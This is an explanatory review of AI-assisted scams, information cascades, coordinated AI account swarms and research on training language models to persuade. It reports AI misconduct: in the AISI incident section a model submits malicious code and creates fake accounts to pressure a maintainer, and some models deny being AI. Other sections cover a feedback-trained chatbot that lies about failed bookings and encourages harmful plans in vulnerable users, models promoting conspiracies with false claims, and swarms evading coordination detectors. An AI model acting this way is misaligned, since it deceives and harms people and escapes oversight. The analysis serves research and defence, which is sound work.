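In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance before suggesting a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom the gangs had forced to work. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

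The researchers tested whether three content filters would detect the early stages. GPT-4.1 wrote 250 conversations of each type, and a conversation counted as flagged if any message set off the filter.

| Conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting, before any request for money | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
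| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues counted every flag on the romance-baiting conversations as a mistake, because the filters had reacted to harmless content. For example, OpenAI's tool labelled affectionate teasing as harassment. The 18.8% flag rate may reflect length, since each conversation had 210 to 350 turns, any of which could set off the filter.

The zero detection rate overstates the filters' failure, because OpenAI's and Google's tools are designed to detect abuse rather than fraud, and the researchers deliberately left out the stage with the incriminating request. The remaining messages were friendly talk, which might be impossible to distinguish from a real friendship. The researchers propose looking for patterns over a longer period, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. But fraudsters often move their targets to encrypted apps early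 on, so the platform where they met may never have access to the investment talk, although the victim's bank can still see the payment.

Fraudsters can also change their stories once detectors recognise them. This particularly affects ConvoSentinel, because it compares new requests with old conversations. *TeleAntiFraud 2.0* (2026) addresses the problem with a benchmark of generated phone calls, released in monthly versions. New versions help only if they include new kinds of fraud as well as new wording. The PreScam reports run from February 2024 to November 2025, so a more direct test would be to train a detector on the older scams and test it on the newer ones. Fraudsters' need for money, information or access changes less than their stories, which is another reason to check for fraud when the request is made.

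### Attacks by language models

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could build trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both to be human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

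The difference in installations is six people. It would be significant in an exact test only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The human and AI partners recommended different apps, the human partners were not experienced fraudsters, and the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. The experiment shows that an AI can pass as a friend for a week and get some people to do what it asks, but it is weak evidence that AI outperforms professional criminals. In a separate test, three models told to pose as human denied being an AI every time the researchers asked.

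All 34 insiders the team interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used AI every day, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. None described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than the models.

Researchers have also simulated scams entirely between models. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), two annotators checked whether each simulated attack, in English or Chinese, had succeeded. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally obtained evidence involving a real target. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was testing whether seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, and had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. Across 10 of 122 runs, models took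 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, but its instructions didn't forbid it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because the model also broke the limits in runs where it had everything it needed.

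The model might have treated the maintainer as part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this in simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. How often any of these models would do this outside a test is unknown.

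The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI discovered the incident because its security team noticed unusual network traffic. No detector of manipulative language helped stop the attack. Maintainers often receive requests to approve code, so a message from one impatient user would look ordinary. The deception was that several apparent users were the same AI agent, which a detector that analyzes each account's messages separately would miss.

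## Tracing influence across many conversations

A convincing message can affect people who never saw it, because those it convinces go on to talk to others. Researchers call this spread a cascade, but the term has two meanings. Economists use it for a series of people who follow earlier people's choices instead of their own information. Social media researchers usually use it for any chain of reposts or replies, whatever led people to join. Either kind can occur without the other, so a post can reach a million people without any of them setting aside their own judgement.

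### Following other people's choices

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) developed the economists' version in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. As an example of their model, suppose everyone in an office receives an email asking them to install a security update. The email is equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent, and installing the update does as much good if the email is genuine as harm if it is fraudulent. People decide one after another, and each sees what earlier colleagues did but not why. Each also has a private impression of the email, which is right two-thirds of the time.

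1. Ruth decides first and follows her own impression.
2. Omar can infer Ruth's impression from her choice. If his own agrees, he does the same as she did. If it doesn't, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ruth and Omar both installed the update, Sam installs it too, even if the email looks suspicious to him.
4. Sam's choice reveals nothing about his impression, so the next person is in the same position as Sam and also installs. So does everyone after that.

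Sam is being reasonable. If the email is genuine, the chance that Ruth and Omar both install is 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. If it is fraudulent, the chance is 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. Their choices favour "genuine" by 5 to 2, which outweighs Sam's 2 to 1 suspicion that the email is fraudulent.

After two people, the office is in a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases, Ruth and Omar chose differently, and the process starts again with Sam. A cascade almost always forms eventually, and it is wrong 29% of the time (2/7). One person deciding alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so even an office of a thousand people does only slightly better. If eleven of them voted by secret ballot, the majority would be wrong only 12% of the time.

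Cascades are also fragile, because even a very long one rests on the choices of a few people. Suppose a security specialist, no more reliable than anyone else, says the email looks fraudulent. The odds that it is genuine fall from 5:2 to 5:4, and the next employee who shares the suspicion will refuse to install, even after a thousand earlier installations.

In the model people see only actions, whereas in a conversation they can give reasons. If Sam writes "installed it, though the sender's address looked odd", everyone else learns what he noticed. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people can see each other's information, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes what they do. People are therefore more likely to keep repeating a mistake in a chat where they only announce their decisions than in one where they explain them.

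In the model, only the people who start a cascade influence others, so measuring influence by who acted after whom wrongly credits those who join later. Uniform behaviour doesn't prove that a cascade occurred, since people may also conform because they fear punishment, like to fit in, or benefit from using what everyone else uses. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs to know what people privately believed before they saw the others' choices.

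### Reconstructing a chain of reposts

Chains of reposts are easier to observe. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), define a cascade as an unbroken chain of retweets with a single origin. If two people independently tweet the same rumour, they start two cascades. The usual measures are:

- **Size**, the number of people in the cascade.
- **Depth**, the largest number of steps from the original post.
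- **Maximum breadth**, the largest number of people at any one depth.
- **Structural virality**, the average number of steps between two people in the cascade. It is low when everyone reposts from one source and high when the post passes from person to person.
- **Speed**, the time a cascade takes to reach a given size or depth.

Three cascades, each with seven people, show how the measures differ. In the mixed cascade, three people repost from the original author, two repost from one of those three, and one more reposts from one of those two.

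| Shape | Size | Depth | Maximum breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reposts from the author | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1.71 |
| Mixed | 7 | 3 | 3 | 2.19 |
| Each person reposts from the one before | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2.67 |

Platforms often hide the shape. Twitter and Bluesky attribute every repost to the original author, so their data make every cascade look like the first row. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, tested how much this matters. Their method gives each earlier sharer a probability of being the person from whom a later one got the post:

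probability = γ × (share of followers) + (1 − γ) × (share based on recency).

Here γ sets how much weight popularity gets relative to recency. Suppose Ruth, who has 9,000 followers, posted something an hour ago, Omar, who has 1,000, reposted it a minute ago, and Sam now reposts it. Follower counts alone would give Omar a 10% chance of being Sam's source, while recency alone would give him nearly 100%. The method gives him 78% when γ = 0.25 and 33% when γ = 0.75.

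When DeVerna and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 Twitter cascades in this way, the ranking of users by influence correlated at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the ranking from the platform's own data. On Bluesky, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.61. Users who wrote the original posts mostly lost influence, and users who passed them along gained it. Nobody outside the platforms has a record of the true paths, so these results don't show that the reconstruction is right. Even the platforms can't be sure of the paths, since a person may see a post in several places before sharing it. A list of a network's most influential users therefore depends partly on the analyst's assumptions.

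Influence is easier to trace in reply threads because a reply usually records which message it answers. *A likelihood-based framework for the analysis of discussion threads* (2012) treats joining a discussion as adopting a behaviour, and so models a thread's growth as a cascade. But a reply can be an objection, so a long thread is not evidence that anybody agreed.

### How persuasion adds up

A simple branching model connects the effect of one conversation to the size of a cascade. Let R be the average number of people whom each convinced person goes on to convince. The first person convinces R others, they convince R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first person, is

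1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

With R = 0.8 the total is 5 people, and with R = 0.9 it is 10. If R is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Small differences in persuasiveness can therefore matter a lot. Suppose each employee who favours callbacks discusses them with eight colleagues and convinces 10% of them, so R is 0.8. Raising the success rate to 11.25% makes R 0.9 and doubles the total. An experiment would need about 9,500 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, so two messages that look equally persuasive in a typical study could have very different effects on a population.

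The average cascade size is also a poor guide to the size of any single cascade. If the number of people each person convinces follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.8, the first person convinces no one in 45% of cascades, and a few large cascades account for much of the average.

The formula assumes that R is the same at every step, that each conversation reaches someone new, that one conversation settles the matter, and that nobody hears the message elsewhere. Real networks break all of these assumptions:

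- **People run out.** If half of Sam's colleagues already favour callbacks, half of his arguments are wasted. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016), in *Do Cascades Recur?*, found that many large Facebook cascades die down and flare up again, but that the most popular ones do so less often as they exhaust the people who might be interested.
- **People differ in reach.** *Social Contagion* (2012), a study of Twitter and the news site Digg, notes that a cascade branches broadly when a very well-connected user joins it.
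- **Repeated exposure may add little.** The same study found that contagion on Digg departs from the standard model, in which each exposure is a fresh and independent chance to persuade, and that this sharply limits how large cascades become.
- **R may change along the way.** Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, examines the possibility that contagion weakens with depth while similarity between sharers grows. Extrapolating from the first few steps would then predict too large a cascade.

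The model is most useful for showing which quantities a claim about spread depends on. A forecast for a particular message needs data on how that message is spreading.

### Predicting which posts will spread

Most cascades stay tiny, so a program that always predicts "small" will nearly always be right. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by predicting whether a Facebook photo with five reshares will reach ten. Ten is about the median for such photos, so guessing would be right about half the time. The study covered 150,572 photos.

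| Information the program used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing of the first reshares | 78.0% |
| Who reshared the photo | 73.0% |
| Structure of the cascade and friendships | 67.1% |
| Who posted the photo | 63.7% |
| Content of the photo and caption | 55.8% |

Timing alone predicted almost as well as all the features combined. Caption words expressing positive feeling, negative feeling or sociability predicted no better than chance. This is weak evidence that language doesn't matter, because counting three types of word misses nearly all of a caption's content. Content may also act through timing. If a witty caption makes people share quickly, adding the caption to a model that already includes sharing speed will barely improve its predictions.

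An item's content doesn't determine how popular it becomes. Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts released the same items in independent settings, and an item's popularity varied widely between settings. Copies of the same Facebook photo also produced cascades of very different sizes, although the early reshares helped predict which copy's cascade would grow largest.

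Newer systems use the text itself. *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines text, images, user data, network structure and timing. On 33,455 cascades from the Chinese platform Weibo, removing the detailed record of timing raised the prediction error by 28%, removing the network structure raised it by 19%, and removing images raised it by less than 1%. The system also used a short assessment of each post's prospects, generated by a language model. Replacing that assessment with the post's own words raised the error by 2%, less than the variation between repeated runs. Zhu and colleagues never removed the text altogether, so it is still unclear how much language contributes.

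Many published accuracy figures are probably too high, because researchers often divide cascades at random between training and testing, so a program is tested on the same news events and bursts of activity it learned from. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. In data on scientific citations, one program's error was 2.5 times as large under the stricter test, and it lost first place. On Twitter and Weibo, the researchers' own program came first under both tests, but the runners-up changed. Programs meant to forecast future rumours should be tested on later periods than those they were trained on.

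### The dispute over true and false news

Vosoughi and colleagues collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017 of stories that fact-checkers had judged true, false or mixed. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False cascades were also deeper, broader and more viral in structure, which the researchers took to mean that falsehood spreads more from person to person.

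Automated accounts did not explain the difference, which remained when the researchers removed them. Popular users did not explain it either, since people who spread false stories had fewer followers. A second sample, which no fact-checking organisation had examined, gave nearly identical results.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, found that the structural differences between true and false cascades disappeared when they compared only cascades of the same size. Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader whatever they are about, so part of the earlier finding needs a different interpretation. Differences between videos, images, news and petitions remained after the same matching, so the method can detect real differences in how things spread.

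The branching model explains how this can happen. Suppose true stories have an R of 0.8 and false ones 0.9, and they are otherwise identical. False cascades will be larger on average, and therefore deeper and broader. On this view, false news is more infectious but spreads by the same mechanism as true news.

The difference in size is still real. Size is also the most reliable of the measurements, because an analyst can count the people in a cascade without knowing who got the post from whom, while measuring depth and breadth requires reconstructing those links. When DeVerna and colleagues reconstructed more than 40,000 of the same cascades with their own method, the larger ones shared less than a fifth of their links with the original versions.

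Why false stories spread further is less certain. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories differed more from what users had recently seen, and that replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, 2021) found that the false rumours themselves contained more negative language and had an average lifetime of 150 hours, compared with 72 for true ones. Both results are correlations, so they don't show that surprise or negative language makes people share.

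### Detecting rumours from replies

A platform might use the replies to find false rumours before fact-checkers do. Replies may contain doubts, corrections or first-hand reports that the original post lacks. But the emotions that Vosoughi and colleagues measured would not be enough. The largest gap, for surprise, was 0.205 on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov scale, which measures the greatest distance between two cumulative distributions. In a sample with equal numbers of true and false rumours, the best possible cut-off on a single measure is right with probability

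(1 + gap)/2.

The figure is 60% for surprise and 55% for disgust, where the gap is 0.102. A program that combines many features could do better, but it would have to wait for replies, and by then the rumour has already begun to spread.

Other detectors use the shape of the network instead of the words. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* reports that standard classifiers could separate misleading articles from mainstream news in this way. The misleading articles spread deeper despite reaching a smaller total audience, so the size of the cascades can't simply explain the difference. But the communities that shared them were also more tightly connected, so a classifier may have learned to recognise those communities. If so, it would wrongly flag a true story that became popular there.

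### Separating influence from similarity in a network

Even a perfectly reconstructed cascade doesn't show that anyone influenced anyone, because homophily can produce the same pattern. Suppose a company has two equally large groups of employees. 50% of one group share any story about hackers, and 10% of the other do. Nobody pays attention to what anyone else shares, but 90% of each person's friends belong to the same group. A friend of someone who shared the story will then share it 41% of the time, compared with 25% for a friend of someone who didn't. An analyst who ignored the groups would mistake this difference for strong contagion.

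The difference would vanish if the analyst compared people within each group. When nobody has recorded the relevant trait, the case that worried Shalizi and Thomas, the amount of remaining bias depends on the data. In one comparison with a randomised experiment, adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97% of the bias in an estimate of social influence. This result is encouraging for habits with a long record, but less so for new behaviour, such as sharing a rumour on a new subject.

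Randomised experiments avoid the problem. The experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts shows that the popularity of the same content can depend on the setting, which similarity between friends can't explain. In experiments on networks, though, participants talk to each other, which can distort the results. Suppose a randomly chosen half of a company's staff read an argument for callbacks, and their support rises by ten points. If conversations with them then raise the other half's support by four points, the measured effect will be six points. Assigning whole offices instead of individuals reduces this error if people talk mostly to colleagues in their own office. But it requires many more participants, because people in the same office tend to change their views together.

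### Cascades among language-model agents

Researchers can control everything an artificial agent sees. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) built networks of 1,000 agents, all running the same small language model. Each agent was instructed to maximise engagement. It read a political post, learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and decided whether to share it too.

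When the same fraction of their contacts had shared a post, these agents were much more likely to share it if they had more contacts. Many theories of contagion instead assume that people respond to the fraction. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share a post shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were inaccurate, and their errors were larger in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.

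A post's wording mattered most when an agent had little other information. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, agents passed on "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. In a sparse network, giving the gun post to 1.6% of agents was enough for it to reach 73%. The reach of the other posts grew only gradually as more agents started with them.

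Once Baumann and Starnini had measured how a single agent responds to each combination of contacts and sharers, they could predict most of the cascades closely without running the whole network. This worked partly because the agents had no memory and received only the post and those two counts. An agent that remembers past arguments, or reads what its contacts wrote about the post, would need many more measurements. The results also describe one model under one set of instructions, so they provide little evidence about people.

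Influence is harder to trace among agents that post in public. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) traces cascades on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, by looking for phrases of two to five words that more than one agent used. It treats the earliest post containing a phrase as the origin. But agents built on the same language model will often produce the same phrase independently, especially if it has only two words. A comparison with agents that have never seen each other's posts would show how much of the overlap occurs without influence.

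### Coordinated AI accounts

Someone who controls many accounts can exploit all of these processes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms" of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a common aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, extend the warning to democracy and development in Africa.

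The main danger they describe is false consensus. People learn from a crowd because they assume its members judged independently, and a swarm makes that assumption false. In the example of the security update, an attacker who poses as the first two employees can start a wrong cascade every time, instead of in two cases out of seven. Voting offers limited protection. If three of the eleven voters are fakes who always back the wrong answer, the majority is wrong 53% of the time instead of 12%.

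The best-studied older influence campaign, which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, had little reach. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. That is plausible, but cheaper posts don't guarantee a larger audience, and their account of what AI swarms could do is mostly a projection.

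Detectors of coordinated accounts usually look for behaviour too similar to be a coincidence, such as identical text or posts at the same moment. A swarm can avoid both by giving each account its own style and schedule. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for subtler patterns, such as accounts whose arguments shift in the same direction together. They don't test how well this would work, and they expect attackers to adapt by imitating real grassroots movements.

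Monitoring accounts for coordination would produce many false alarms, because the detector compares every pair of accounts, and 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million looks coordinated by chance, the detector will flag about 50 innocent pairs. Supporters of a genuine campaign are more likely than unrelated accounts to look coordinated, because they read the same appeals and post in the same week. A convincing test would therefore mix a known swarm of coordinated accounts with supporters of a real campaign on the same issue, and count how many of each the detector flags.

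## Limiting the use of influence measures to build persuasive agents

A program that estimates how strongly a message will influence someone can also choose which message to send. Ruth could have a language model draft twelve arguments for callbacks, use the program to score each for its likely effect on Sam, and send him the highest-scoring one. A fraudster could do the same to get Sam to reset a password. The program is therefore dual use, a term for tools and findings that can serve both protective and harmful ends.

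### From a score to a training reward

Ranking drafts by score leaves the language model unchanged, while reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward to train the model to produce high-scoring messages more often. Neither method requires anyone to know why a message works.

Researchers first used influence as a reward for agents that play games. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent's reward combined its winnings with its causal influence on the other agents' actions:

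reward = α × winnings + β × influence.

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. In two games about gathering apples from a limited supply, groups with the influence reward collected more apples in total than groups without it. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movements signalled to another agent that there was an apple out of view.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward is the same whether or not the influence benefits anyone. The game researchers acknowledged that an agent's moves might influence others in uncooperative ways. They argued that messages were safer, because a listener that learns only from its own winnings will ignore messages that don't help it. But such a listener can learn what to ignore over a very large number of rounds, while Sam hears the payroll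 story once.

For conversations with people, the obvious reward is a shift in belief. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that is rewarded after each turn for any change in a simulated listener's openness to a proposal, and at the end for the listener's final decision. Because the turn-by-turn reward depends on change, the model earns nothing extra for a listener who was receptive from the start. The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8% for the best ready-made model. The listeners were simulated, so these figures don't show how well the model would persuade people.

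### Training and instructing models to change people's minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how talking to language models affected people's political opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues, for an average of nine minutes per conversation. The researchers measured opinions before and after the conversations and used a control group.

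GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, which here predicts how far a reply will shift the listener's belief. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies and the reward model picked one. The table compares this method with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

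| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for the model's original training | 1.59 |
| Reward model picks the replies of open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks the replies of companies' own models | 0.63 |
| Further training on successful past conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
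| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 in place of GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. According to the study's summary, such training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. The instruction to rely on facts raised the average effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, a gain of 27%.

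OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o produced the biggest difference in the table. OpenAI has not published its methods, so outsiders can't tell what made the newer version more persuasive. Evidently, a model's persuasiveness can change a great deal between versions even when no outside researcher supplies a score to train on.

Each additional checkable factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation between all the conditions they tested. They randomised the instructions rather than the claims, and an instruction to use evidence may also have other effects, such as making a model sound more confident. The instruction does not help every model, because it roughly halved GPT-5's effect in the later experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le.

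The more persuasive conditions also tended to be less accurate. A model with web search judged 81% of 466,769 claims accurate, and on a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so a listener heard roughly nine or more inaccurate claims instead of about two. Using the reward model with open models lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, and the newer GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the older one.

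The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply many facts may run out of accurate ones. The inaccuracy is easy to miss in training because a reward based on belief shift doesn't fall when a claim is false, so a developer who watches only the reward will see improvement.

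The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would shift the views of those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

### Manipulation learned from users' approval

A developer can also reward influence by accident. Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs up, and companies have an incentive to train on those ratings. A model can earn a good rating by helping the user, but also by hiding bad news or encouraging what the user already wants to do.

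Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed and users gave lower ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the model learned to say that it had made the booking. In another, users in therapy-like conversations gave high ratings to replies that supported harmful plans, such as using drugs, and the model learned to give such replies.

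In a further test, only 2% of users rewarded such replies. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such behaviour is hard to detect because a test on 100 randomly chosen users would include none of these users 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰), and a test that included a few would still produce a good average score. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

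The remedies were unreliable. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had a judge model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to catch. Filtering training data with a detector can therefore push a model towards manipulation that the detector misses.

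All of these users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the study doesn't show how often real users would produce the same result. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and adopt their views, arises mainly in earlier stages of training rather than from training on people's preferences. The two findings are compatible, because Williams and colleagues' model already agreed with users' political opinions before they trained it on ratings, and did so more afterwards. A developer who stops training on user ratings would remove one cause of manipulation but should still test for sycophancy.

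### Promoting and correcting conspiracy beliefs

If false claims aren't what persuades people about politics, a model might be less persuasive when arguing for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The experiments then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. Fact-checks rated 91% of the theories false.

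| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

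Most of the models were therefore about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. Participants also rated the version of GPT-4o that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against them, so users' ratings would be a poor safeguard.

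Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by almost two thirds and barely reduced the helpful one. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as usual. It could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so checking claims one at a time would not catch every misleading argument.

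The instruction to be accurate probably matters more for conspiracy theories than for most political arguments, because a case for or against a tax can draw on plenty of true facts, while a case for a false conspiracy theory has few good ones. The instruction protects people only if whoever controls the chatbot wants it to be accurate. A propagandist would leave the instruction out, so the developer would have to build the constraint into the model.

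GPT-5.2 appears to have such a constraint. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Participants assigned to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it 14.0 points less.

After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a theory, a second conversation rebutting its false claims reduced belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This suggests that researchers can undo the effects of such an experiment. It is weaker evidence that corrections work against propaganda, because participants received the correction immediately and from the people who had arranged the deception.

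The last experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it increased that share by only 8.8 points for Claude and 8.5 for Grok, and these increases could be due to chance. If people behave the same way on real platforms, false beliefs created by a chatbot will spread less than the chatbot's effect on private opinion suggests.

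### Does the same score help attackers and defenders equally?

The weak link between text scores and belief shifts, which Shen and colleagues found in their PUPPET study, makes a useful test. GPT-4o's rating of a conversation's persuasiveness correlated at 0.137 with the size of the participant's shift. Suppose a score has the same correlation with the true effects of an attacker's draft messages. If scores and effects both follow bell curves, choosing the highest-scoring draft improves the average effect by

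gain = correlation × spread of the drafts' effects × expected lead of the best draft.

With twelve drafts, the best one scores about 1.63 standard deviations above average. If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, the attacker gains 0.137 × 3 × 1.63, or about 0.7 points per message. The gain is small, but it takes little effort and applies to every conversation.

A defender might use the same score to find the 10% of conversations that changed people's beliefs most. Flagging the 10% with the highest scores would catch about 15% of these conversations, compared with 10% if the flagged conversations were chosen at random. The attacker gains more from the score because the attacker only needs an improvement on average, while the defender has to be right about particular conversations.

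The manipulation labels in PUPPET barely correlated with the size of belief shifts, so an attacker who rewarded a model for producing text that received those labels would make it hardly any more persuasive. But an attacker can still use a public detector to discard the drafts it flags, which makes the attack harder to detect, much as the filter did in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment.

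Auditors can detect a chatbot's influence more easily than platforms that screen individual conversations. An auditor can randomise the chatbot's aim and compare averages across conversations, as in the experiment with professional analysts, so they don't need to detect influence in any single one. Experiments that measure belief shift therefore help auditors about as much as they help attackers.

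### What to publish

Open publication lets other researchers check results and helps the public learn what chatbots can do. Costello and colleagues had to name models and test them on harmful requests to make the comparison that gives developers a reason to copy GPT-5.2's behaviour. Secrecy would also leave this knowledge with companies that can run such experiments on their own users. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations, so some attackers may not need the research.

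The case for restriction rests mainly on the risk from small models that anyone can download. In *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) stress that people can train very small, widely available models to persuade as well as huge private ones. Someone who does this avoids whatever safeguards the large companies have built.

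Publishing a trained reward model saves an attacker much more work than publishing the finding that factual claims persuade. The finding is easy to use and impossible to take back, and in the *Science* study an instruction based on it added about as much persuasion as the reward model did. But the study's reward model was built from 56,283 conversations, which at nine minutes each would take about 8,400 hours of people's time to replace.

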